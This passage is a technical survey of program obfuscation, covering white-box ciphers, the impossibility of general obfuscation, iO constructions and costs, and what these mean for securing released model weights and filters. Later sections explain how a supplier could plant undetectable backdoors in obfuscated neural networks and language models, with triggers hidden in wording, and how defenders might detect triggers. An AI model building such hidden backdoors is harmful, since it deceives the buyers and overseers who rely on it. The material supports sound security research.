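The obvious repair is to allow only pairs W₀ and W₁ that give the same output for every input. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a general method for disguising programs, has this restriction for the same reason. It guarantees only that nobody can efficiently tell apart the disguised versions of two equal-sized programs that compute the same function. With the repair, the developer may be able to win the game, but a win shows only that the release hides which of several equivalent versions the developer started from. If two models differ only in the order of their neurons, randomly shuffling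 the neurons would be enough to win.

### Clear definitions and the value of delay

The cryptographer Boaz Barak distinguishes well-defined security from what he calls fuzzy security. A scheme has well-defined security if its designers state exactly what an attacker must not be able to do, so that anyone can check whether an attack refutes the claim. The claim need not be proven, and it may be false. Fuzzy security rests on a vaguer assurance. People rely on a scheme until an attacker breaks it, and then the designer adjusts it and tries again.

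By this standard, TaylorMLP was fuzzy, and so is *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023), a tool for obscuring models inside phone apps. It renames layers, moves the weights out of the model file into the program code and inserts extra layers that do nothing. It defeats existing tools for reading such models with little loss of speed. Zhou and colleagues say that it makes reading a model much harder, but they do not say how hard it would be for someone who wrote a new tool for the purpose.

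The indistinguishability game supports Barak's case for precise definitions, even though this particular definition turned out to be useless. Because Yang and colleagues wrote the game down exactly, a few lines of reasoning are enough to find the flaw and suggest a repair, which nobody could do with the word "irreversible". Precision also matters more in security than elsewhere, as Barak argues, because ordinary testing shows how a program behaves for ordinary users, while an attacker deliberately looks for the case that nobody tested.

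Companies that sell white-box software have a reasonable answer to this. *Exploiting Linearity in White-Box AES* notes that business need keeps the field active even though all published white-box versions of AES have been broken. A talk on DCA, *Hiding your white box designs is not enough*, argues that a defence can be imperfect and still succeed commercially if an attack costs more than it earns. Alpirez Bock and colleagues give the example of a football broadcast. If extracting a key takes two days and the match lasts two hours, the attacker gets the key too late to watch the match live. The company can send out a new program with a new key before the next match, so attackers have to start again each time.

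DCA weakened this argument by making attacks largely automatic, so that they require little effort. Once an attack has succeeded against a design, extracting the key from another program with that design can take seconds. Regular updates then protect the key only if each one changes the design as well as the key.

This strategy does not work for a released model, because its developer cannot recall the copies already made and, as Yang and colleagues point out, cannot easily switch to another scheme when the first one fails. The first successful attacker can also post the recovered weights, so the defence has to hold against every attacker. The attack on TaylorMLP was published about eight months after TaylorMLP itself. Since the attack takes minutes, the delay reflects how long it took for someone to publish a serious attempt, which a developer cannot plan around.

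The value of a delay depends on what the developer wants to protect. New models quickly overtake old ones, so a company that keeps its weights secret for a year might protect most of their commercial value. Dangerous knowledge goes out of date more slowly. If a disguise were all that kept users from restoring a model's ability to help with biological weapons, breaking that disguise would be almost as harmful five years after the release as on the first day.

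## The theorem that general obfuscation is impossible, and what survives it

A white-box cipher hides one key in one kind of program. A general obfuscator would take any program and return a version that does the same thing but reveals nothing about how it works. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues defined this goal precisely and proved it impossible. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of their paper, also defines a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which cryptographers have since learned to achieve in theory.

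### What an obfuscator must do

An obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) that must give the same output as P on every input. O(P) may be larger and slower than P, but only by a polynomial amount. If the polynomial is n², for example, a program of 1,000 instructions can grow to a million instructions but not to 2^1,000.

Without this limit, a table listing the output for every possible input would be an excellent obfuscation of any program with fixed-length inputs, because the table contains only what queries would reveal. But a table for 128-bit inputs would need 2^128 rows.

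The security requirement is called virtual black-box (VBB) security. Whatever an attacker can work out from O(P), someone who can only query P must be able to work out too. Barak and colleagues make this exact by comparing an attacker A, who holds O(P), with a simulator S, an algorithm that receives only P's size and the answers to its queries. For every efficient attacker there must be an efficient simulator such that, for every program P,

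|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| is negligible

S^P means S can query P. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the program gets larger, as 2^−k does when k grows. The output 1 or 0 is the answer to some yes-or-no question about P, such as whether the first bit of its hidden key is 1. If an attacker with the code can answer correctly 90% of the time, someone who can only query P must be able to do so about 90% of the time.

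The definition limits the attacker to one bit of output because, with longer outputs, it would be easy to prove VBB security impossible. Anyone who holds O(P) can output O(P) itself, which is a working program for P. Someone with only queries can't write such a program if the function is hard to learn, as AES with a secret key seems to be.

A copy of the code is not much of a secret, so this argument alone would not worry someone who only wants to hide a key. Barak and colleagues therefore chose the one-bit definition, which is the easiest to satisfy, and proved that no general obfuscator can satisfy even that.

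### The proof for two programs

The proof starts with two programs that share two secrets, a and b, each a random string of k bits:

C(x) = b if x = a, and 0 otherwise

T(Q) = 1 if Q(a) = b, and 0 otherwise

T takes a program Q as input, runs Q on a, and checks whether the result is b. Suppose k is 4, a is 0101 and b is 1001. C returns 1001 for the input 0101 and 0000 for the other 15 inputs. T returns 1 when its input is C, or any other program that turns 0101 into 1001.

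An attacker who has obfuscated versions of both programs runs O(T) on O(C). Obfuscation does not change what the programs compute, so O(T) runs O(C) on a, gets b and returns 1. This works however thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled the code, because the attacker only has to run the programs, not understand them.

If the attacker instead has the code of a program Z that returns 0 for every input, the same attack gives 1 only if b is all zeros, which happens with probability 2^−k. An attacker with the code can therefore tell C from Z almost perfectly.

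Someone who can only query the programs can almost never do this. C and Z differ only on the input a, so querying them doesn't help without guessing a. Querying T helps only if the submitted program turns a into b, and a program written without knowing the secrets does this with probability 2^−k. After q queries, the chance of learning anything is about q/2^k. If k is 128, a billion billion queries give a chance of about 3 in 10^21.

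The simulator must therefore output 1 about equally often whether it queries C or Z. But to match the attacker, it would have to output 1 every time with C and almost never with Z. No simulator can do both, so no obfuscator can give both programs VBB security.

T has to stop running Q after some number of steps, because Q might run forever. Since O(C) can be only polynomially slower than C, the designer of T can choose a step limit that gives O(C) enough time to finish.

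### From two programs to one

The definition of VBB security covers one program at a time, so the proof has to combine C and T. This is easy for programs that accept inputs of any length. The combined program P takes an extra bit that selects which part to run:

P(0, x) = C(x) and P(1, x) = T(x)

The attacker makes two copies of O(P), sets the extra bit to 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and runs the second copy with the first as its input.

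This doesn't work for circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates with a fixed number of input bits. A circuit that accepts 1,000 bits might take a million bits to describe, so nobody could feed it a copy of itself. Barak and colleagues solved this by letting the attacker submit the circuit one gate at a time. In their new version, T holds a secret encryption key and has three functions:

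- It returns an encryption of each bit of a.
- Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, such as AND, it decrypts the bits, applies the gate and returns an encryption of the result.
- Given k encrypted bits, it decrypts them and returns a if they match b.

The attacker starts with the encrypted bits of a and works through the gates in the obfuscated copy of C, using T to apply each one. A circuit with a million gates takes about a million short requests. The result is an encryption of C(a), which equals b. The attacker submits this encryption to T and receives a. Running the copy of C on a then gives b, whereas Z would give 0.

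Someone who can only query C doesn't have its gates, so they can't submit those gates to T. They can ask T to apply gates of their own choosing, but they would need a circuit that turns a into b, and the encryption hides a.

The encryption in this proof requires one-way functions, but an efficient VBB obfuscator would itself provide one. Obfuscating a program that returns a hidden bit on a secret input would be easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Any such obfuscator would therefore supply the one-way function that the proof needs to rule it out, so the result needs no unproven assumption.

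The paper also gives a stronger version, which does assume one-way functions. This version adds a part to the program that, on input a, returns the source code of T and another secret string. An attacker can then recover the full original source code from any program that computes the same function, while someone who can only query the program cannot tell the extra string from random bits. Unlimited computing time would not help the obfuscator, since every program that computes the same function reveals the secret.

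### Weaker requirements and simpler programs

This proof rules out an obfuscator that works for every program. It doesn't show that any particular useful program is impossible to obfuscate, and Barak and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived". But the paper also shows that a designer largely can't avoid the problem by protecting only ordinary cryptographic programs, allowing a few errors or sticking to very simple programs.

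Take digital signatures. Let U be a program from the stronger proof, with a secret string s that any working copy of U reveals. Barak and colleagues modify a secure signature scheme so that each signature on a message m has three parts:

(ordinary signature of m, U(m), signing key ⊕ s)

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or. To people who see only signatures, s looks random, so it hides the key. But anyone who has a program for making these signatures can recover U from it, find s and calculate the signing key. The modified scheme is as secure as the original in ordinary use, but no white-box version can protect its key.

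The same paper constructs encryption schemes and pseudorandom functions with this flaw. A pseudorandom function's outputs look random to anyone without its key. These constructions rule out a general method for turning any secure cipher or signature scheme into a secure white-box program. They do not prove that AES or ECDSA has the flaw, so the long record of broken white-box designs for them is separate evidence.

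Allowing errors does not help much either. Suppose that, for each input, the obfuscated program has a small probability ε of being wrong, depending on the obfuscator's random choices. If one-way functions exist, there are still programs whose source code an attacker can recover with probability at least

1 − ε·p(k)

where p is a polynomial. If p(k) were a million and ε were one in a billion, the attacker would succeed at least 99.9% of the time.

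This is hard to prove because an obfuscator could examine its copy of C, predict which requests the attacker will send to T, and put the errors on exactly those requests. Barak and colleagues therefore have the attacker use fresh random encryptions of the same bits in each request. The obfuscator can then predict at most the two bits and the type of gate, which have only 64 possible combinations, and it can make T fail only rarely on any of them.

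They left open whether a general obfuscator could exist if the obfuscated program only had to be right on most inputs and might always fail on a particular few. In 2013 Nir Bitansky and Omer Paneth ruled this out too, even if the program only has to be right on slightly more than half of all inputs. Their proof assumes trapdoor permutations, which are one-way functions that rearrange their set of inputs and that anyone who knows a certain secret can reverse.

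Restricting the obfuscator to simple programs would avoid the impossibility theorem only if the programs were very simple. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, much like a neuron that activates when its weighted sum is large enough. The class TC0 consists of polynomial-sized circuits of these gates whose number of layers stays fixed as the inputs get longer. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold had shown that TC0 circuits can compute pseudorandom functions if it is hard to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Barak and colleagues built their counterexample from these functions, so under the same assumption TC0 contains programs that nobody can obfuscate.

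### Programs that escape the theorem

If someone can learn a function exactly by querying it, its program is trivially obfuscatable. For example, take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 7

and suppose that everyone knows it is linear. Querying (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives 7, 10 and 5, which is enough to write a program for f. The owner can make these three queries, write the program from the answers and publish it. This satisfies VBB security because the published code contains nothing that the queries didn't reveal. But it protects nothing, since anyone with black-box access could have written the same program.

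VBB obfuscation is more useful for some functions that are hard to learn. A point function, for instance, accepts one secret input and rejects all others, like a password check. Nobody can learn it without guessing the password, and researchers have found ways to obfuscate it under suitable assumptions. The program C in the impossibility proof is a point function except that it returns b instead of accepting. C becomes impossible to protect only when an attacker also has T.

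### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues suggested indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as a goal that their proof does not rule out. An iO obfuscator must also preserve the function and cause at most a polynomial slowdown, but its security requirement compares two programs instead of comparing code with queries. For any two programs P₁ and P₂ of the same size that compute the same function, and for every efficient attacker A,

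|Pr[A(O(P₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(P₂)) = 1]| is negligible

The impossibility proof depends on an attacker telling the obfuscated version of C from that of Z. VBB security requires the two to look alike, because nobody can tell the original programs apart with a reasonable number of queries. iO requires obfuscated versions to look alike only when the original programs agree on every input. C and Z give different outputs on input a, so iO allows an attacker to tell them apart.

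iO is easy to achieve with unlimited computing time. The obfuscator lists all circuits of the same size as P in alphabetical order and publishes the first one that computes the same function as P. Two equal-sized circuits for the same function always lead to the same published circuit, so it can't reveal which one the developer started with. This takes far too long to be useful, but it means that an argument that applies even to obfuscators with unlimited time, like the one against VBB, can't rule out iO.

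Two small neural networks show what iO hides:

A(x) = 3·relu(2x − 4) + 5·relu(x + 1)

B(x) = 5·relu(x + 1) + 3·relu(2x − 4)

The networks have the same neurons in a different order, so their files differ but their outputs always match. At x = 3, for example, both give 6 + 20 = 26. After iO, nobody can efficiently tell which file the developer started with. Likewise, iO hides whether the developer wrote 3·relu(2x − 4) or the equivalent 6·relu(x − 2), provided the two programs are the same size. But nothing can hide the kink at x = 2, because it is part of the function.

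If the developer changes the weight from 5 to 5.1, the network computes a different function, so iO gives no direct guarantee about the two versions. In a larger network, even reordering the neurons can change the function, because the order of addition affects rounding.

### The best possible obfuscation

iO may seem too weak to be worth having, since it only directly hides differences that do not affect the output. However, Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient iO obfuscator hides at least as much as any other obfuscator could, as long as the original program is first padded to a suitable size.

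Let I be an efficient iO obfuscator and R any other obfuscator, even one not yet invented. The developer pads P to the size of R(P) with gates that do nothing. The padded P and R(P) then have the same size and compute the same function, so iO guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell I(padded P) from I(R(P)).

Anyone who has R(P) can run I on it, so I(R(P)) can't reveal anything that R(P) doesn't. I(padded P) therefore reveals at most negligibly more than R(P) does. The developer gets the protection of R without needing to know how R works.

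Suppose, for example, that some white-box version of a cipher hides its key. The developer could then apply iO to an ordinary copy of the cipher, padded to the same size, and the key would be hidden just as well. But if every program for that cipher reveals the key, as happens with the specially built schemes in the impossibility proof, so does the version protected by iO. The developer can't tell from the guarantee which case applies to a particular cipher.

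iO could also help people who want to remove protection. Suppose a company marks each customer's copy of a program to trace leaks, without changing any of the program's outputs. A customer can run the marked copy through an iO obfuscator. The result is indistinguishable from an obfuscated copy of the unmarked program, padded to the same size, so the company can't reliably find its mark in one without also finding it in the other. Barak and colleagues prove from this that efficient iO is incompatible with even a weak form of such watermarking. The proof doesn't apply if the mark changes the program's output on some secret input, in which case iO might help to hide the mark.

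### Attackers with side information

The original impossibility proof uses specially constructed programs, but a later one covers whole families of ordinary cryptographic functions. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) considers attackers who have some information besides the obfuscated program. If iO exists, no function that looks sufficiently random has VBB security against these attackers. The result applies to every pseudorandom function, and to encryption and signature schemes that use a pseudorandom function to make their random choices.

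The proof builds on the observation that code is a short description of a function. Suppose O(f) takes a million bits to store, and choose a list of inputs for which the answers of f total two million bits. Someone with only queries can collect these answers but can't write a million-bit program that reproduces them. This is because such a program would almost certainly not exist if the answers were truly random, and no efficient method can tell the answers of f from random ones.

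The side information is an encrypted bit. Anyone can decrypt it with a program of at most a million bits that gives the right answers for the list. Witness encryption makes this possible by locking a message so that any solution to a chosen puzzle opens it. An attacker who holds O(f) can decrypt the bit, because O(f) is such a program, but someone who can only make queries can't.

Witness encryption is easy to build from iO. The developer obfuscates a program that checks a proposed solution and returns the secret bit if the solution is correct, and 0 otherwise. If the puzzle has no solution, the program always returns 0 whatever the bit is, so iO hides the bit. The puzzle in the proof does have a solution, O(f), but it would have none if f were truly random. Someone with only queries can't tell the difference, so the bit stays hidden from them.

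In this version, whoever prepares the side information must know about f. Bitansky and colleagues also prove a version in which the side information depends only on the public family that f belongs to, not on f's secret key. This side information is an obfuscated program that takes another program as input, runs it on the list and returns a scrambled summary of its answers. An attacker can run this program on O(f) and get the summary, but someone who can only query f has no program short enough to submit.

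Neither proof shows how to extract a key from an obfuscated cipher alone. In the encrypted-bit version, for instance, the attacker learns a secret that somebody put into the side information. The results matter most when an obfuscated program is part of a larger system, because attackers then see other messages that may depend on the same secrets. A designer who wants to prove such a system secure usually can't assume that the attacker has only the obfuscated program.

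The results also expose a weakness in the original definition of VBB security, which requires that a simulator exist for every attacker but not that there be any way to find it. Bitansky and colleagues show that requiring a single simulator that works for every attacker, given the attacker's code, is equivalent to requiring security with side information. If iO exists, this stronger form of VBB security is therefore also impossible for functions that look random.

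### The 2020 construction

Researchers proposed the first candidate iO scheme for all circuits in 2013, but for years the known constructions relied on new assumptions that few people had tested. In August 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai presented a construction whose security follows from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied.

Two of the assumptions concern linear equations with errors. In learning with errors, every equation is slightly wrong, while in learning parity with noise, most equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong. Both problems appear infeasible to solve when they are large enough. The construction also assumes that pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. The remaining assumption is that a standard problem about pairings, a kind of function on elliptic curves, is hard.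 In 2022 the same three researchers showed that the learning with errors assumption was unnecessary.

The construction first builds functional encryption, in which each key is tied to a particular function. Applying the key for a function g to an encryption of x reveals g(x) and nothing else about x. Earlier work had shown how to turn a sufficiently compact form of functional encryption into iO. In outline, the published program contains a single encryption of both P and an empty list of input bits, along with a key for each bit of input.

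To run P on the input 01, a user applies the first key and gets two encryptions, one of P with the list 0 and one of P with the list 1. The user keeps the one with 0 and applies the next key, which gives encryptions of P with the lists 00 and 01. Applying the final key to the encryption with 01 reveals only P(01). The user can run P on any input this way, but P stays encrypted throughout.

This process is very slow because each key has to run the entire encryption method inside a decryption. *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (Suegami, 2025) identifies this repeated encryption as the computationally intensive step that newer designs are meant to avoid.

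A large quantum computer could also break the assumption about pairings, so researchers have tried to build iO entirely from lattice problems, which are thought to resist quantum computers. But Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report that all current lattice constructions rely on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken. No one yet knows whether any form of iO can withstand quantum computers.

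### What obfuscation costs now

Cryptographers did not expect the early constructions to be fast. In *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, a survey for general readers, Barak called the obfuscators of the time proofs of concept and thought that large-scale use might be decades away. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Schneier (2020) welcomed the result of Jain, Lin and Sahai as an important theoretical advance but warned that even simple calculations would take days, an estimate that now looks too low.

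Some restricted methods have run on real computers. *HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017) gives times of about 3.3 hours to obfuscate a point function with an 80-bit input and three minutes to evaluate it once. An ordinary password check does a similar job almost instantly, and a general obfuscator would have to handle much more complicated programs.

The most developed attempt at a practical general method is Diamond iO, from a team that includes researchers at the Ethereum Foundation. It replaces the repeated encryption with matrix multiplications. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate in the June 2026 revision of *Diamond iO* that this makes the step that turns functional encryption into iO at least 2^118 times faster. Diamond iO's security depends partly on a new assumption called all-product learning with errors.

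The enormous speed-up affects only one part of the calculation. Suegami and colleagues estimate that the improved step takes less than 10^−31 percent of the time needed to run an obfuscated program, and that decryption takes most of the rest. Even if the improved step took only a billionth of a second, the whole run would take more than 10^24 seconds, or 30 million billion years. They describe iO as still far from practical.

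Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, reached a similar conclusion in an essay that month. According to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*, he called the running times "literally galactic" and wrote that with cautious settings the expected time exceeds the lifetime of the universe. He also hoped that researchers and AI tools would reduce the computation required by many orders of magnitude, now that the basic possibility is established.

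The team has also measured a partial implementation. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, a newsletter from the Zero Knowledge podcast, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. The complete method would probably need more time and storage. In July 2025 Suegami noted that the code encrypted only a fixed key instead of a whole circuit, left out a required hashing step and used settings that might be too weak to be secure.

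A circuit that takes four bits of input has only 16 possible inputs, so a 16-row table would be a perfect obfuscation and would fit in a few bytes. Obfuscation becomes useful only when a table would be too large to publish. *Machina iO*, PSE's roadmap for 2026, sets a target of 64-bit inputs for the third quarter and describes this as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". A table for 64-bit inputs would have about 18 billion billion rows.

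## What the obfuscation results rule out for released weights

The impossibility theorem covers some neural networks, as it must to matter for released weights. According to *Perfect diffusion is TC^0* (2025), theorists proposed TC0, the class of threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, in the 1980s to model neural networks.

Two ReLU neurons can reproduce a threshold gate exactly. If s is the number of inputs that are 1, the expression

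relu(s − 1) − relu(s − 2)

equals 0 when s is 0 or 1, and 1 when s is 2 or more. A ReLU network can therefore compute anything a threshold circuit computes, with about twice as many neurons. This includes the unobfuscatable functions that Barak and colleagues found in TC0. A network that computes one of them gives away its secret, however thoroughly the developer disguises the weights. Networks with more layers can imitate any logic circuit, so for them the theorem doesn't need the assumption about factoring behind the TC0 result.

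*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proved something similar for transformers. With a fixed number of layers and enough blank tokens as working space, they compute exactly the functions in TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found that the type of attention and the width of the network hardly affect this result, but numerical precision does. The transformers reach TC0 if the number of bits per value grows slowly with the length of the input, but only AC0, a weaker class without threshold gates, if it stays fixed. Barak and colleagues have no counterexample in AC0. Real models use a fixed number of bits but also have a maximum input length, so neither description settles what a particular model can compute.

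Language models usually pick their tokens at random, so they produce a probability for each reply, but the impossibility theorem still applies to them. Barak and colleagues left open whether general VBB obfuscation is possible for programs that take no input and only produce random samples, but language models take prompts as input. The impossibility extends to randomized programs that take inputs because an ordinary program is a randomized program that ignores its random bits.

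### "No universal method" and "not this model"

It is easy to take the theorem to mean that nobody can protect a released model. There are two claims here, and they differ in the order of "every" and "some":

- **No universal method exists.** For every obfuscator, there is some program whose obfuscated version gives away more than queries would.
- **This model cannot be protected.** For the particular model that a developer wants to release, every obfuscator fails.

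Barak and colleagues proved the first claim. They also proved the second for programs they built for the purpose, but nobody has proved it for a trained language model.

Public-key encryption shows that a task no obfuscator can do for every program may still be possible for particular programs. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested creating it by taking an ordinary cipher, building the secret key into the encryption program and publishing a scrambled version. Everyone could then encrypt messages, but only the owner of the key could decrypt them. Barak and colleagues constructed secure ciphers for which no obfuscator can do this. Yet public-key encryption is in daily use. Each such scheme is a particular cipher whose encryption program its owner can safely publish.

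The programs in the impossibility proof contain a part that runs other programs, checks whether they reproduce a secret, and gives a special output if they do. There is no obvious reason that training on text would produce such a part. But nobody has classified which functions are exceptions to the theorem. The exceptions include functions that anyone can learn exactly from queries, which are trivial cases, and a few others, such as password checks. Barak and colleagues doubt that limiting a program's computing power will yield many more, since any class rich enough for cryptography contains their counterexample. They think it more promising to restrict what the functions do. A positive result for language models would therefore have to rely on a special property of trained models, and no one has identified a suitable one.

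The second claim is difficult even to state precisely. VBB security requires one simulator to work for a whole family of programs. If the family contains only one model, the simulator can have the answer to the attacker's yes-or-no question built in, which satisfies the definition without protecting anything. A meaningful claim would have to cover a larger family, such as all the models a training method might produce from different random starting points.

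### An oracle without an owner

Even if a perfect obfuscator for language models existed, anyone who downloaded an obfuscated model would have an oracle on their own computer, and the developer could not limit the rate of queries, log them or shut the model off.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, describe releasing an obfuscated model as an advantage for companies, because users would pay for their own computing and learn nothing beyond the model's answers. Virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation would give that level of secrecy, but their theorems use indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which has a weaker guarantee. They also point out that obfuscation does not prevent attacks that need only inputs and outputs, such as working out whether a person's record was in the training data.

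Many attacks on models use only the model's outputs. The program that beat KataGo used only the outputs of KataGo's network, so it would work just as well against a perfectly obfuscated copy. Attacks that need huge numbers of queries would be easier against such a copy than against a hosted model, because no provider could notice them or ban an account. Attacks on any filters the developer had built into the release would be easier for the same reason.

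Perfect obfuscation would prevent the holder from reading the weights, watching the model's internal values, or making most kinds of direct modification, including edits to chosen weights. Without readable weights, the holder would have to estimate gradients from queries. They could still run the model in private.

### What a developer could still hope to achieve

The theorem is only one of the obstacles to protecting released weights, and for some goals a much simpler argument is decisive.

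| Goal | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Hiding the exact weights | Achievable in principle with iO |
| Stopping copies from running | Impossible for a simpler reason: a copy of a working program also works |
| Preventing distillation | Impossible for a simpler reason: the model's answers are the training data |
| Binding a filter to the model | The theorem rules out a universal method; iO can do it in some cases; open for language models |
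| Preventing further training | Impossible to prevent completely, because of distillation; open whether it can be made as expensive as distillation |
| Hiding one embedded secret | The theorem rules out a universal method; achievable with iO for suitable secrets |
| Tracing leaks | The theorem rules out a universal method if the mark leaves every output unchanged; open for marks that alter some outputs |

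**Exact weights.** iO can hide which of several equivalent sets of weights the developer started from, but an attacker could use any of them equally well. It is not known whether an obfuscated language model could hide every readable set of equivalent weights. iO guarantees only that it hides them as well as any other method that produces a program of similar size.

A developer can make a program depend on something outside it, such as a server or a special chip. The released file is then not a complete program, so the obfuscation results don't apply to it directly.

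An attacker with enough computing power can always distill a released model by training a smaller, faster model on its answers. Yang and colleagues therefore limited the attacker in their efficient-inference game to less computing than a single run of the released model. Slowing the released model down makes distillation require more computing power, but it does the same to legitimate use. Only capabilities that a student model cannot learn from examples are safe from distillation. For instance, if a model encrypted messages with a built-in AES key, a student trained on the encrypted messages would not learn to do the same.

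**Filters.** A developer could combine a model and its filter into one program, so that

P(x) = a refusal if the filter blocks x, and the model's answer otherwise

and publish an obfuscated version of P. The hope is that nobody could cut the filter out. With iO this works if there is another program that gives the same outputs as P but never contained the blocked answers.

For example, if the model is a table of eight answers and the filter blocks the fifth, P gives the same outputs as a table whose fifth entry is a refusal. Once the developer pads the two programs to the same size and applies iO, nobody can efficiently tell the obfuscated versions apart. Since the second table doesn't contain the blocked answer, nobody can efficiently extract it from the obfuscated version of P.

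It is unclear whether a suitable second program exists for a language model. It would have to match the filtered model's output exactly on every permitted prompt, and the knowledge behind the blocked answers may also influence the permitted ones.

The theorem rules out an obfuscation method that works for every model and filter. The stronger impossibility proof uses a program U that reveals a secret string s to anyone who has a working copy of U. Suppose a model computes U and also outputs s in reply to one particular prompt, which a filter blocks. People who can only send queries never learn s, but anyone who holds the program can work it out from the unfiltered part that computes U, however the program was obfuscated.

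**Further training.** The holder can always write a new program that answers some prompts itself and passes the rest to the obfuscated model. For larger changes, the holder can distil the model into an ordinary network and fine-tune that. At best, obfuscation can make tampering as much work as distillation. That would still be much better than current defences, which attackers have usually undone with modest training.

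Barak and colleagues proved that if a mark for tracing leaked copies must leave every output unchanged, no marking scheme is secure for all programs that are hard to learn from queries. Their counterexample is a program whose source code anyone can reconstruct from a working copy, and the reconstructed version carries no mark. If a program is easy to learn from queries, an attacker can use its answers to write an unmarked version. The proof does not cover marks that change the output on a secret input, but such a mark would probably not survive distillation, because the student model's training data would almost never include that input.

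### What a supplier could hide from a buyer

Obfuscation helps whoever writes a program keep secrets from whoever receives it, and the writer may be dishonest. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a contractor selling a loan model to a bank could hide a backdoor in it even if the bank reads the weights, but only in a very simple kind of model. Kalavasis and colleagues extend this result to any training method, provided that the bank expects to receive an obfuscated model.

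An honest contractor in this scenario trains a network, converts it into a logic circuit, applies iO to the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The first conversion rounds each input to k bits and adds an error of at most L/2^k, where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the inputs change. With L = 100 and k = 20, the bound is about 0.0001. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if iO exists for circuits, this procedure obfuscates neural networks.

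A dishonest contractor adds a backdoor before the obfuscation step. The program treats the last digits of an application as a password followed by a digital signature, and approves the application if both are correct. It checks the password with a pseudorandom generator, a function G that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. The contractor picks a secret 128-bit password p, and the program stores only the 256-bit value G(p). A submitted password q is correct if G(q) equals the stored value.

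The proof that nobody can detect this backdoor compares three programs:

- The **backdoored** program stores G(p).
- The **decoy** program is identical except that it stores a truly random 256-bit string.
- The **honest** program has no password check, but the contractor pads it to the same size.

Nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored program from the decoy, because the output of G looks random. In the decoy, the password check almost certainly never succeeds. G has at most 2^128 outputs, and there are 2^256 strings of that length, so the chance that any password leads to the stored string is at most 2^−128. The decoy therefore computes the same function as the honest program, and iO makes the two indistinguishable. So the bank can't tell the backdoored program from the honest one, even with all the weights.

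The signature prevents reuse, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction, because it has to match the rest of the application.

The version for language models puts two complete models, one honest and one malicious, into a single program. Text has no last digits in which the user could hide a password, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume a way of hiding bits in the wording, for instance through a pattern of spelling mistakes. This version has no signature, so someone who intercepts a triggering prompt and knows the hiding method could reuse the password.

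They call the constructions purely theoretical, and nobody could run such a model with today's indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). They also mention defences, such as the bank adding a little noise to each application, which would scramble the last digits, or a company having another model correct the spelling in every prompt. A contractor who expected these defences could design around them. The bank's safest course is to refuse obfuscated models, since the proof doesn't show how to hide this backdoor in ordinary weights.

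### Catching a trigger when it arrives

A buyer who can't find a backdoor in advance may still be able to recognise its trigger. Christiano and colleagues study a game that makes this precise. Let F be a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all circuits up to a certain size.

1. The attacker picks a function f from F and a distribution of inputs.
2. The game draws a random input x* from that distribution to serve as the trigger.
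3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with x*, and has to say whether the input is a trigger.

The order of these steps matters because an attacker who could choose f after seeing x* could pick an f with an oddity at x* and an f* with an oddity somewhere else. In both cases, the defender would see a function with one odd input and could only guess.

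With unlimited computing, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. Roughly, it measures how flexible the class is. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − c·ε·VC(F))

where c stays between two fixed positive constants. If the VC dimension is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the defender fails on the order of one time in a thousand. If it affects one input in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guessing.

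The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from random examples and compare the function's answer to the suspicious input with the relearned version's prediction. Each round of learning uses at most about 1/(5ε) examples, so the chance that they include an input where the backdoor changed the answer is at most about one in five. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. This strategy takes exponential time in general, but an efficient version exists for any efficiently learnable class.

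Reading the program can be even faster. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and outputs the answer at the leaf it reaches. To change the answer for very few inputs, an attacker needs a long chain of tests. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more at most about once in a million. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a very deep leaf, without running the tree on any other input.

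Obfuscation defeats both approaches. Christiano and colleagues prove that if iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing when F contains all polynomial-size circuits. Their attacker takes a pseudorandom function with a secret key K and publishes an obfuscated program for it as f. After seeing x*, the attacker punctures the key, so that it still works on every other input but gives no clue to the right answer for x*. The backdoored program f* contains the punctured key and the hard-coded wrong answer for x*.

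The proof uses a third program, which contains the punctured key and the right answer for x*. This program computes the same function as f, so iO makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* in a single stored bit, and nobody who has only the punctured key can tell whether that bit is right. The defender therefore can't distinguish f from f*. Relearning also fails, because the function's answers look random.

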